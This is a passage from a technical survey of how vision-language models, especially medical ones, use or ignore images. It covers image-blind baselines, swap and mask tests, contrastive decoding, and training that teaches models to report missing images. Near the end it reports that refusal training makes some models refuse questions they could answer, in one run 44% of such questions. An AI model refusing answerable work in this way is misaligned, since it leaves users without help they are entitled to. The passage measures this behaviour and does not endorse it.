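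Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, looked for this in three variants of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One had no medical training, one had learned from medical questions in text only, and one had learned from medical questions with images. The researchers took 100 questions from each of four medical sets and tested each question with its real image, a grey one and a shuffled one, meaning a random image from the same set. Besides the image gap, they used three measures:

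visual reliance = accuracy with real image − accuracy with shuffled image

image sensitivity = P(answer with real image ≠ answer with shuffled image)

hallucinated visual reasoning = P(reasoning makes a visual claim, and both answers are the same)

A visual claim is a statement such as "the scan shows an irregular mass" that adds something to the question.

| Variant | Accuracy, real image | Visual reliance | Image sensitivity | Visual claim and same answer | Same answer, among responses with a visual claim |
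|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 56.5% | 12.7 points | 48.2% | 38% | 54.5% |
| Text-only training | 56.2% | 10.5 points | 50.0% | 40% | 53.4% |
| Training with images | 58.8% | 10.0 points | 39.8% | 43% | 60.9% |

The variant trained with images was the most accurate and changed its answers least often when the images changed. Zafar and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that 60.2% of its answers ignored the image entirely. If "yes" and "no" are equally common as correct answers, about half of the random replacement images have the same correct answer as the original, so the model's answer should stay the same. Likewise, a model that correctly describes two healthy livers and answers "normal" both times would count as hallucinating.

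The comparison between variants is more useful, though it has a similar problem. Training with images lowered image sensitivity by 8.4 points. The paper's other figures imply that about half of this drop came from fewer switches between one wrong answer and another. A model that makes fewer random switches has not necessarily become worse at using images.

On VQA-RAD, training with images lowered sensitivity from 43% to 29% but raised visual reliance from 9 to 17 points. The researchers attribute the higher reliance to better text shortcuts. But a shortcut based only on the question gives the same answer whichever image is shown, so it adds nothing to visual reliance. More likely, the model changed its answer less often, but a larger share of its correct answers depended on having the right image. With 100 questions, chance could also explain some of this pattern.

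The clearest evidence for shortcuts comes from PMC-VQA, the dataset used for the image-based training. Accuracy rose from 50% to 57% with real images and from 29% to 48% with grey ones, so the model improved much more at answering without the image than with it.

On PathVQA, a set of pathology questions, the variant trained only on text scored 56% with the real images and 65% with shuffled ones. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −21 to +5 points, so the result does not establish that the correct images reduced accuracy.

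### Correct descriptions of an image that isn't there

Bhowal and Mahanta cite earlier medical work in which text cues changed models' explanations more than image cues did, and in which accuracy and the quality of explanations diverged. A doctor who sees a detailed and accurate description in a model's reasoning might therefore be wrong to take it as proof that the model used the scan.

Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *OPENMEDREASON*, provide a way to examine the reasoning itself. Their benchmark has about 1,500 questions based on figures from biomedical papers. GPT-5-mini turned a reference explanation for each question into a checklist of claims about what the image shows (perception), general medical knowledge, and the steps that connect the evidence to the answer (rationale). Presence is the share of these claims that a model's reasoning addresses, and correctness is the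 share of those that it gets right. The reasoning score is

score = ⅓ · Σ presence × correctness

with the sum taken over the three kinds of claim. The researchers then replaced every image with a blank one.

| Model | Accuracy, image | Accuracy, blank | Reasoning score, image | Reasoning score, blank | Change in perception score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 54.9 | 70.5 | 41.0 | −48% |
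| GPT-5-mini | 67.7 | 50.4 | 70.9 | 44.2 | −48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.3 | 43.3 | 67.1 | 32.8 | −76% |
| OctoMed 7B | 51.2 | 38.6 | 59.8 | 33.2 | −48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on OpenMedReason | 78.5 | 58.9 | 77.8 | 54.3 | −41% |

Accuracy fell by about a quarter of its original value in every model, or 13 to 20 points, and the reasoning score fell by 30–51%. Baghbanzadeh and colleagues infer that models can sometimes recover an answer from the text but can't produce well-grounded reasoning without the image. But the two percentage drops are hard to compare, because guessing keeps accuracy on closed questions well above zero and helps less on a checklist of specific claims.

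Four of the five models kept more than half of their perception score, which measures how well they describe the image, when the image was removed. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 34 out of 100 without the image, compared with 65 with it. The models could presumably infer from the questions what the images were likely to show, even though the researchers had designed the questions to prevent this. Part of the perception score that models earn with the image may therefore also come from inference.

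A large drop on this measure is not necessarily bad. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest drop, which could mean that it invented wrong findings or that it more often declined to describe a blank image.

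## What does accuracy without the image show about grounding?

Researchers tested systems without images long before models wrote out chains of thought. An image-blind baseline is a system that receives only the question, and its score is a reference level for systems that also receive the image.

Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, studied VQA, a large set of questions about everyday photographs. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and a system that said "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" would score 87% on those questions. The question writers could see the photographs, and people rarely ask whether a picture contains a clock tower unless it does. A network given only the question scored 48.2%, compared with 54.4% for a similar network that also received the photograph and 60.4% for the best model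 in the comparison.

Goyal and colleagues then rebuilt the dataset. For each question, workers looked through 24 photographs similar to the original for one that changed the answer. A model that ignores the photographs gives the same answer for the original and the new one, so it gets at least one wrong. These pairs became part of VQAv2, which Deng and colleagues later used in their experiments with false passages.

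The best model trained on the old set scored only 54.2% on the new one, which the researchers took as confirmation that models had been exploiting language. But the question-only network's score fell by about as much, to 41.4%, so the best model's lead over it was 12 points on the old set and 13 on the new one. Pairing had made the answers harder to guess without much changing the benefit of having the photograph.

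### Recent benchmarks without their images

Asadi and colleagues, who measured how often models describe missing images, also measured how often the resulting answers are right. They gave six question sets, three of them medical, to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two generations of Gemini Pro (2.5 and 3), and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual question sets ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical sets at the upper end.

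The mirage score, a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them, includes correct guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that reads every scan perfectly and guesses at random without one gets a mirage score of 50%. If its accuracy with scans drops to 70%, its score rises to 71%, even though its guessing hasn't improved. A high mirage score can therefore come from poor reading of images as well as from clues in the text.

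Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and question set, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. Their figures for Gemini-3-Pro contradict this on two sets. On the microscopy questions of MicroVQA, it answered 335 of 1,042 correctly without images (32%) and 68.8% with them, a gain of 37 points. On the medical questions of MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 38% without images and gained 40 points with them.

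Their most striking result comes from ReXVQA, a set of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. They trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 of these questions, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it outscored all the frontier models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A model trained on enough of these questions must therefore be able to infer many of the answers from the wording of the questions and options. The radiologists had not practised on 100,000 questions from the same source, so the comparison doesn't measure medical skill. The result is a strong reason to distrust ReXVQA scores as a measure of vision, but it is not evidence of how the frontier models got their scores.

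The researchers propose a procedure called B-Clean to repair existing question sets. Each model first answers every question without images. The researchers then delete any question that at least one model gets right and compare the models, with images, on the rest. This removed about three quarters of the questions from three sets. The table gives accuracy with images, in per cent, before and after cleaning.

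| Question set | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

Luck accounts for many of the deletions. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on 1 − (4/5)³ = 49% of the questions. B-Clean would therefore delete about half of a set even if every question required the image.

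The procedure keeps only questions that all three models answered wrong without the image, so in many of them a wrong option probably looks more plausible than the right one. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options.

The models' ranking changed on two of the three sets, but only in second and third place. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by 1.1 points, or about five questions. Asadi and colleagues present the cleaned scores as relative and do not claim that models never use images.

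### Being able to ignore an input and ignoring it

The same argument arose earlier in research on text. In natural language inference, a model decides whether a statement follows from a premise. Models that see only the statement do surprisingly well, because the people who wrote the statements left clues to the answer in the wording. Many researchers concluded that models trained on such data ignore the premise.

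Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested that conclusion in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They chose examples that were likely to contain such clues, then edited the premise to change the right answer. In one, a girl walking an ox through a green field became a girl riding an ox across the Sahara, so the statement "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" went from false to true. A model given both the premise and the statement got 75–90% of the edited examples right in seven of eight categories, and 42% in the other.

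A good score from part of the input thus shows only that a model could ignore the rest. Some models do ignore it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets, and concluded that models trained on full inputs may still rely on one part, depending on the task and the data.

Accuracy without the image doesn't show whether a model uses the image when it has one. Suppose two models answer 100 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, and the wording points to the right answer in 70 of them. Model A always answers from the wording. Model B answers from the scan when it has one, with 70% accuracy, and from the wording when it doesn't. Both models score 70% with the scans and 70% without them.

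| Number of answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the real scan | 70 | 70 |
| Correct without a scan | 70 | 70 |
| Of the 70 correct with the scan, changed by a same-label swap | 0 | 21 |
| Of the 70 correct with the scan, changed by an opposite-label swap | 0 | 49 |

Both models have an image gap of zero and a mirage score of 100%, but swapping the scan for another one distinguishes them. Model B reads the new scan correctly 70% of the time, so it changes its answer in 70% of swaps to a scan with the opposite label. It changes its answer in only 30% of swaps to a scan with the same label, because it does so only when it misreads the new scan.

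### Swapped and masked X-rays

Lotfinia and colleagues tested these swaps on eight systems, using 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Five are vision-language models, and two are language models that received only the question. The eighth, RAD-DINO, is an image encoder with a simple classifier for each finding, and it received only the image. The columns after accuracy show the percentage of correct answers that changed.

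| System | Accuracy | Same-label swap | Opposite-label swap | Mask over the finding | Equal mask elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 72.2 | 17.7 | 59.5 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | 22.3 | 53.6 | 29.8 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 25.7 | 48.4 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2 | 23.9 | 53.5 | 33.5 | 15.3 |
| MedGemma-27B (question only) | 55.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
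| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6 | 13.6 | 15.0 | Too few cases | Too few cases |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (question only) | 40.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the vision-language models, Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B, use the X-ray. Replacing it with a scan that had the opposite label changed about half of their correct answers, compared with about a quarter for a scan that had the same label. Covering the finding also changed more answers than covering an equal area elsewhere.

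LLaVA-Med said Yes to every question it answered, whatever scan it received. This strengthens the suspicion that its answers barely moved in Bhowal and Mahanta's grey-canvas experiment because it had made little use of the images to begin with. However, Lotfinia and colleagues ran a converted copy of LLaVA-Med without checking it against the original, and on CT and MRI scans the model does vary its answers. Mistral-Small-4 changed its answers about equally often under both swaps, so it reacted to new pictures without following the finding. (The researchers ran it in a compressed 4-bit version.)

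Accuracy would not have revealed this division. Without any X-rays, MedGemma-27B outscored two models that had them and came within 3 points of MedGemma-1.5-4B, which uses them. Answering Yes every time would have scored 100% on the 452 questions where the finding was always present. MedGemma-27B scored 91.8% on those, more than Gemma-4-26B, because it answers Yes to 93% of questions about findings.

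The mix of questions also affects comparisons with doctors. In the first version of their paper, which covered nine systems, Lotfinia and colleagues reported that a text-only model's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from a radiologist's. The current version includes 200 cases, half of which had the finding. Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on these, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. On another 80 cases, all of which had the finding, LLaVA-Med scored 100% by answering Yes every time, while three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%.

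A model can also use the image for one disease and not for another. In the four systems that use the image, swapping in an image with the opposite label changed 67–92% of correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the swap changed only 2–6% of correct answers in three of the four systems.

Even a changed answer does not prove that the model found the disease. The replacement scan matches the original only on the label, and a scan with fluid around the lungs may also show a drainage tube or come from a portable machine, so the answer could depend on one of these features instead of the fluid. When Lotfinia and colleagues kept only replacements taken from the same view, the division between the systems stayed the same, which rules out the view as the cause but not other features.

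A model's confidence cannot replace these tests. Qwen3-VL-32B gave an average probability of 82% to the correct answers that changed when a mask covered the finding, and 94% to those that stayed the same. This gap is consistent with the additive rule that Barua and colleagues fitted, because a smaller change is enough to flip an answer close to the decision threshold.

### Default answers and refusals

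An image gap of 10 points means that at least 10% of the answers changed from right to wrong when the image was removed or replaced. It doesn't show whether they changed because the model lost the evidence or because it has a fixed response to a missing image.

Lotfinia and colleagues found such a fixed response when they replaced the X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Whenever the three vision-language models that use X-rays answered a question about a finding, they answered No. These models would appear to depend completely on the image if every patient had the finding. If no patient had it, they would score 100% without a scan, and the image gap would be zero or negative.

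Responses also varied with the method of removal. With no image at all, Gemma-4-26B declined to answer any of these questions, and Qwen3-VL-32B answered Yes to 30.5% of them.

Default answers can distort multiple-choice results too. In *LiteMedCoT-VL*, Ma, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested five small models on PMC-VQA, a set of four-option medical questions, with the images removed.

| Model | With image | Without image | Image gap |
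|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 53.9% | 36.5% | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48.7% | 32.9% | 15.8 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 41.5% | 21.9% | 19.6 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 39.1% | 32.3% | 6.9 |
| InternVL2-2B | 31.7% | 21.9% | 9.8 |

Without the images, SmolVLM2 and InternVL2 scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, probably because they answered A nearly every time. A is correct for 21.9% of the questions. The researchers suggest that both models defaulted to the most frequent correct letter, but that letter is B, and always answering B would have scored 31.9%. If InternVL2 had done that, it would have scored slightly higher without the images than with them, and its image gap would have disappeared.

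They also conclude that their own fine-tuned model relies on image content, but they did not include it in this test. That omission matters because Zafar and colleagues found that training on PMC-VQA made a model much better at answering without the image.

Refusals can enlarge an image gap in a different way. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) picked 60 Italian medical exam questions that they judged to require the image, and replaced each image with a blank placeholder. Accuracy fell by 27.9 points for GPT-4o (from 83.2% to 55.3%), 8.5 for GPT-5-mini, 5.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.4 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

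Felizzi and colleagues describe GPT-4o as having the strongest visual grounding of the four models, though they also report that its accuracy fell largely because it refused to answer. The refusals show that GPT-4o detected the problem, but they are weak evidence that it reads real images more closely than the other models, since all four scored between 82% and 88% with the images in place.

The small drops in the other three models are also ambiguous. In one question, the text gave a skin growth's size, colour, texture and margins, which is enough for a diagnosis without the photograph. Exam questions may also have appeared in the training data, and the researchers did not check for this. Gemini's drop is between one and two questions out of only 60.

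### What the question gives away

The image gap depends as much on the questions as on the model. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) gathered 540 images from 21 public question sets covering charts, documents, everyday scenes and mathematics. Six open models answered 40–69% of the original questions correctly with the images, but only 5–9% without them. Guessing among a few options would have scored higher than that. In Asadi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images. Much of this large difference probably comes from the format and subject of the questions.

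A model's accuracy without the image can depend heavily on the kind of question. In *SurgCheck*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B on questions about video frames from gallbladder operations. A typical question is "What action is the bipolar performing?" Surgeons use each instrument for a narrow range of actions, so the word "bipolar" is nearly enough to answer it. On questions about actions, the model scored 79.4 with the image and 72.6 without it. On questions about which tissue an instrument was acting on, it scored 52.6 with the image and 47.8 without it.

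They also kept the image and replaced the names in the questions with "the tool", identified by a red box, an arrow, its position or the hand that held it. The scores fell to 29.7 for actions and 36.9 for tissues. This test is more informative than removing the image because it shows what the model can do with the picture when the text no longer helps. Part of the fall may come from the unfamiliar wording, as the model had trained only on questions with names.

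The results were different for spatial questions. When the model had to identify one anatomical structure by its position relative to another, it scored 20.3 with the image and no names, and 11.1 with the names and no image. On questions that asked for the instrument, action and tissue together, it scored 16.5 and 6.4 respectively. The image helped with both kinds of question, although the model answered most of them wrongly with or without it. Reporting a single image gap for the whole set would hide this difference.

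### Why a damaged image can be enough

The same model can seem very different depending on whether its image is removed or heavily damaged. Lan and colleagues tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on POPE, which asks whether a photograph contains a given object, and on two broader test sets. The table shows their results as percentages, averaged over the seven models. At a noise level of 0.75, the picture is three parts noise to one part original.

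| Question set | Original image | Half blacked out | Three quarters blacked out | Noise at 0.75 | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 96 | 87 | 78 | 67 | 51 |
| A-OKVQA | 85 | 75 | 68 | 68 | 46 |
| MME | 85 | 78 | 73 | 76 | 53 |

Accuracy on POPE fell to chance without the image. With three quarters of the image blacked out, the models still got 78% right. Noise lowered accuracy more on POPE, where Gemma-3-12B dropped to 54%, but on the other two sets every model stayed well above its score without an image.

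Lan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models' reliance on vision is shallow. They also mention a less worrying possibility, that images are redundant. A photograph of a dog contains far more evidence of a dog than anyone needs to recognise one.

Suppose a dog covers 16 patches of a photograph, and an experimenter deletes 75% of all patches at random. The chance that at least one patch of the dog survives is

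1 − 0.75¹⁶ ≈ 0.99

If the model needs at least three of the 16 dog patches, the chance that enough remain is still about 80%. A model that relied only on the remaining patches of the dog would therefore keep most of its correct answers after losing most of the picture.

The encoder adds more redundancy by mixing information between patches. When Lan and colleagues deleted 75% of the visual tokens after the encoder had processed the whole photograph, accuracy on POPE fell by only about 3% for Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. Blacking out 75% of the photograph before encoding lowered their accuracy by 18 points. Mixing may not be the only reason for the difference, because the remaining scattered tokens may also have sampled the whole scene, while a black area can cover an entire object.

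The chest X-ray experiment gives the clearest evidence that a model can rely on the image even when masking part of it rarely changes the model's answers. RAD-DINO takes only the image as input, so all its answers depend on it. Yet masking the region a radiologist had marked changed only 6.3% of its correct answers, a smaller share than for any of the three vision-language models that use X-rays.

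Two radiologists also kept most of their correct answers when the marked region was covered. One changed 38% of them and the other changed 13%, while the three vision-language models changed between 21% and 28% on the same cases. Covering the region could leave evidence visible, because some findings affect both lungs or leave signs elsewhere, and some of the marked boxes were inaccurate. When Lotfinia and colleagues counted only cases where one of the radiologists had rated the box as accurate, the two radiologists changed 62% and 24% of their correct answers.

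Redundancy can't explain everything, because some models kept their answers when the object was gone. Lan and colleagues used an image generator to replace the object in the question with an unrelated one, which made the right answer No. LLaVA-1.5-7B still said Yes in 63% of cases and Qwen3-VL-4B in 27%, probably because of the rest of the scene, since a baseball field suggests a baseball glove. Such an answer depends on the image, but it relies on the surroundings instead of the object in question.

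Lan and colleagues also measured the difference between log p(yes) and log p(no), and it shrank when they covered the object, even where the answer stayed the same. If this difference falls from +5 to +1, the model still answers Yes, so neither its accuracy nor its flip rate reflects the drop.

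## What makes a model use the image or report that it is missing?

A vision-language model can neglect an image it was given, or answer as if it had an image when it received none. Fixing one fault does not necessarily fix the other. For example, CheXthought-VLM depended on the X-rays it received but still invented findings when it received none. Some remedies therefore aim to strengthen the model's use of an image that is present, while others teach it to report that the image is missing.

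### Training on true and false passages

Deng and colleagues, who coined the term "blind faith in text", tried to reduce it by fine-tuning two models on 1,000 examples. They split these equally among plain text, ordinary questions about images, and image questions paired with a matching, corrupted or irrelevant passage. The correct answer stays the same whichever passage is used, so a model lowers its training loss by checking the passage against the image. The table shows percentage accuracy on new VQAv2 questions.

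| Input | LLaVA-NeXT-7B, before | After | Qwen2-VL-7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 79.5 | 77.5 | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| Matching passage added | 92.3 | 87.6 | 92.8 | 87.0 |
| Corrupted passage added | 28.7 | 71.3 | 50.8 | 82.7 |
| Irrelevant passage added | 79.4 | 77.3 | 83.7 | 84.0 |

The gain under corrupted text is very large for so little training. Instructing LLaVA-NeXT-7B to focus on the image raised its accuracy to only 34.3%. The improvement from training carried over well to phishing screenshots but hardly at all to LLaVA-NeXT-7B's answers about mathematical figures.

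Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by one to two points on questions without a passage, and it also reduced the benefit of true text. A matching passage added 7.3 points to Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy before fine-tuning but only 2.8 after, so this model resists false text partly by relying less on all text. The training data may encourage this, because half of the relevant passages were false. Notes in a patient's file are presumably right far more often, and a model trained on this mixture could rely on them too little.

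### Subtracting the answer to a distorted image

Contrastive decoding changes how a model chooses its words and requires no training. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, run the model on the original image v and on a noisy copy v′. Noise weakens the visual evidence but leaves the model's prior. As they added noise to a picture of a black banana, for instance, "yellow" and "green" gained on "black". If ℓ is the model's score for a word w, the method calculates

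new score = (1 + α) · ℓ(w | v) − α · ℓ(w | v′)

where α sets the strength of the correction and is normally 1. Suppose "yellow" scores 2.5 and "black" 2.0 with the original picture, and they score 2.4 and 0.5 with the noisy one. The new scores are 2.6 for "yellow" and 3.5 for "black", so the model switches to the right colour. Because subtraction can also promote nonsense, Leng and colleagues first discard any word less than a tenth as probable as the leading one.

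They reported F1 gains of up to 7.4 points on POPE, the test about objects in photographs. (F1 penalises both missed and invented objects.) Later tests were less favourable. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *CONCOR* that the method helps only if the distortion lowers the correct word's score more than the wrong word's. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B pick the object in a photograph from five options, and compared the scores before discarding any words. The original method favoured the correct object on only 41.6% of questions. Accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.2%, and to 63.3% when they tripled α.

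AvisC, a variant that alters the model's visual representations instead of adding noise to the picture, raised accuracy to 83.1%, and to 87.2% with the larger α. So the idea can work, but its success depends heavily on how the distortion is made.

Chen and colleagues also explain how a benchmark score can rise without the model using the image better. Discarding unlikely words is enough to reduce invented objects. On yes-or-no questions, the original method raised the rate of correct "yes" answers from 74.4% to 76.6%, but it also raised the rate of false "yes" answers from 8.1% to 10.4%. A tendency to say "yes" can improve the total score if the test rewards it. *ClearSight* (2025) reports that processing the distorted image also makes the model much slower, and that the subtraction can make its text less coherent.

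The additive rule from the experiments on conflicting evidence suggests that contrastive decoding would give an image more weight relative to supplied reasoning. Suppose a note contributes +2 towards "no fluid" and a clear scan contributes −3, for a total of −1. If the noisy scan used in the second run contributes nothing, that run gives +2, and the corrected total is 2 · (−1) − 2 = −4. The scan now counts twice and the note once. But if the scan never arrived, both runs have the same input and the total stays at +2, so the method can't reveal that the scan is missing.

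### Rewarding a model for reacting to the image

Reinforcement learning can include a similar comparison in the training itself. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 errors from a model trained only to give correct answers and attributed 67% of them to misreading the image. They added a term to the training objective based on the ratio

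p(response | full image, question) / p(response | masked image, question)

The masked image has 60% of its patches covered. A high ratio means the response is much more probable with the full image than with the masked one, so training for a high ratio should favour responses that use the image.

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 61.7% across the reasoning tests, and from 54.1% to 59.4% on those that depended most on the image. About three quarters of the gain on these image-dependent tests came from a single counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%.

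A model can also raise the ratio by making the response less probable with the masked image, without reading the full image any better. Giving the term too much weight sharply lowered the score. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 47.9% without the term, 49.9% at a weight of 0.02 and 34.4% at 0.04. A collapsed 7-billion-parameter model filled its reasoning with unrelated words. Wang and colleagues prevented collapse at moderate weights by penalising uncertainty in the model's output for both versions of the image. They suggest that covering the whole image, which made collapse more likely, teaches a model to attend to an image regardless of its content.

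Two later methods are more selective about which words they train. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) measures how much the model's prediction for each token changes without the image. *CPPO* (2026) applies its visual training only to tokens that depend on perception. It also compares a change that removes information from the image with one that preserves it, and encourages the model to react only to the first. This follows the same logic as swapping in X-rays with opposite and matching labels, and a model that reacts to every change does poorly.

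### Similar medical images with different answers

Zafar and colleagues, in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, trained a medical model, CORAL, to distinguish images that look alike. For each training image, they searched for a "hard negative", a very similar image with a different recorded answer. The reward is

R = 1[answer is correct] + 0.5 · 1[answer changes with the hard negative]

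where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. A model that ignores the image can earn at most 1, while one that answers correctly and reacts to the swap earns 1.5.

However, a wrong answer also earns 0.5 if it changes. The hard negatives may be unreliable too, because each recorded answer appears to belong to that image's own question. Two images with different recorded answers could therefore still have the same right answer to the current question. Some pairs had a similarity of 1.00, which suggests nearly identical images, and for those the reward could encourage the model to change an answer that should stay the same.

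CORAL scored 63.3% on 400 questions from four medical datasets, compared with 56.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it started from. The visual hallucination rate fell from 14% to 6%. Zafar and colleagues define this rate as the share of questions a model gets wrong with the real image but right when the image's patches are scrambled.

Yet CORAL, whose training rewarded changed answers, changed them less often than the original model, at least under scrambling. It gave the same answer with the real and scrambled images on 69.8% of the questions, compared with 51.8% for the original model. This stability probably explains part of the lower hallucination rate. Useful changes, from a wrong answer with the scrambled image to a right one with the real image, also fell from 26.8% to 22.5% of the questions.

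It is also unclear how much of the accuracy gain came from the hard negatives, because the comparison includes no model trained on the same questions without the extra reward. The largest gain, 15 points, was on PMC-VQA, one of the sources of the training data.

### Visual reasoning without words

A model that reasons in words can write a false observation and then rely on it. *MedLVR* (Xi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds a reasoning stage that produces no words. For eight steps, the model feeds its last layer's vector back in as the next input instead of using it to choose a token. Each step can still draw on the image and the question, and the model then writes its answer.

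Extra steps need not contain anything visual, so the researchers trained them with boxes that mark the relevant region of each image. They average the visual tokens inside the box to get a target e, and minimise

loss = answer loss + λ · (distance of the eight vectors from e)

where λ sets the importance of the target. A second stage uses reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and adjusts both the wordless steps and the text. The finished model doesn't need boxes.

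To test whether the model used the marked region, Xi and colleagues covered it in 200 images that they had kept out of training, and compared the effect with covering random regions of equal size. Covering the marked region lowered accuracy by 10.7 points more than covering a random one. For a model trained on the same questions without the boxes or the extra steps, the difference was 4.7 points. (The 10.7 figure comes from a version of MedLVR whose reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers but did not directly adjust the wordless steps.)

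The method made answering about 15% slower, but its main drawback is the amount of data it needs. The first stage used 1.2 million examples, each with a question, an answer and a box. Software wrote about half a million of the questions from diagnostic labels, without access to the images. Experts checked 1,200 of these and accepted 91.7%.

### When a wider image gap means little

Xi and colleagues also report that MedLVR has a wider image gap, which they treat as evidence that it depends more on visual input. But the gap can also widen because a model does worse without images. Suppose a model scores 70% with images and 60% with blank canvases. A remedy that raises the score with images to 76% widens the gap from 10 points to 16. A remedy that lowers only the blank-canvas score, to 54%, also widens the gap to 16 points, and one that teaches the model to decline every blank canvas widens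 it to 70, but neither improves how the model reads images.

We therefore need to look at both accuracies. The table compares the MedLVR model with one trained on the same questions without boxes or extra steps, and the CORAL model with the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Model and test | Accuracy with image | Accuracy without image | Image gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedLVR, MMMU medical questions, blank | 48.1 → 56.6 | 38.8 → 40.0 | 9.3 → 16.6 |
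| MedLVR, VQA-RAD, blank | 60.7 → 65.9 | 33.6 → 32.0 | 27.1 → 33.9 |
| MedLVR, PMC-VQA, blank | 49.6 → 53.6 | 35.1 → 34.4 | 14.5 → 19.2 |
| CORAL, four medical sets, blank | 56.5 → 63.3 | 43.5 → 51.0 | 13.0 → 12.3 |
| CORAL, four medical sets, omitted | 56.5 → 63.3 | 34.5 → 50.8 | 22.0 → 12.5 |

Most of MedLVR's 6.8-point increase in image gap on VQA-RAD came from higher accuracy with real images, though 1.6 points came from lower accuracy with blank ones. CORAL's accuracy with images rose by about as much, but its gap with omitted images nearly halved because it became much better at answering without them. Anyone selecting models by image gap alone would have rejected CORAL despite its improved accuracy with images.

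The gap is even less suitable as a training target, since a model can widen it by doing worse without the image. The masked-image ratio has the same weakness, although Wang and colleagues limit the risk by also rewarding correct answers. A swap test is harder to pass this way, as long as it includes replacement images that should leave the answer unchanged.

### Teaching a model to decline

None of these remedies rewards a model for reporting that its image is missing. Ahmed and colleagues attribute mirages to the lack of examples of such reports in ordinary training, and they add them through a method they call support completion. They paired each of 3,000 questions with its correct image, a black canvas, a wrong image from the same domain and a wrong image from another domain, which gave 12,000 examples. The target for the correct image is the usual answer, and the target for the other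 three is a short statement that the image is blank or does not show what the question is about.

An earlier stage of the full recipe trains the projector to match questions with their images. Without the refusal training, this stage raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45% to 73%, so learning to match questions with images evidently does not teach a model to decline to answer.

Across ten base models, the full recipe lowered the mirage rate on blank and wrong images from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the averages over four training runs were:

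| Image supplied | Response measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black canvas | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image, another domain | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image, same domain | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image | Refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

A model can easily detect a black canvas without reading the question, but another patient's chest X-ray is much harder to detect because it looks like the kind of image the question refers to. Mistaking that X-ray for the right one is also the more dangerous error in a hospital, and the training prevented only about a third of these mirages.

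The refusals depend on training with examples of bad images. When black canvases were the only bad images in training, the model still produced mirages for 92% of wrong images. Training on unanswerable questions about correct images left the overall mirage rate at 77%. The model apparently needs practice in checking whether the image fits the question, as well as a general tendency to refuse.

The drawback is that the model also refuses questions it could have answered. The four Qwen runs refused between 3.5% and 25% of questions shown with the correct image, and the runs with the fewest mirages refused most. One run of InternVL3-8B refused 44% of such questions, and its accuracy fell from 53% to 36%. Developers can adjust the balance between mirages and false refusals after training by changing the score of the token that begins a refusal. In one Qwen run, this cut false refusals from 29%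 to 10%, with a mirage rate of 10%.

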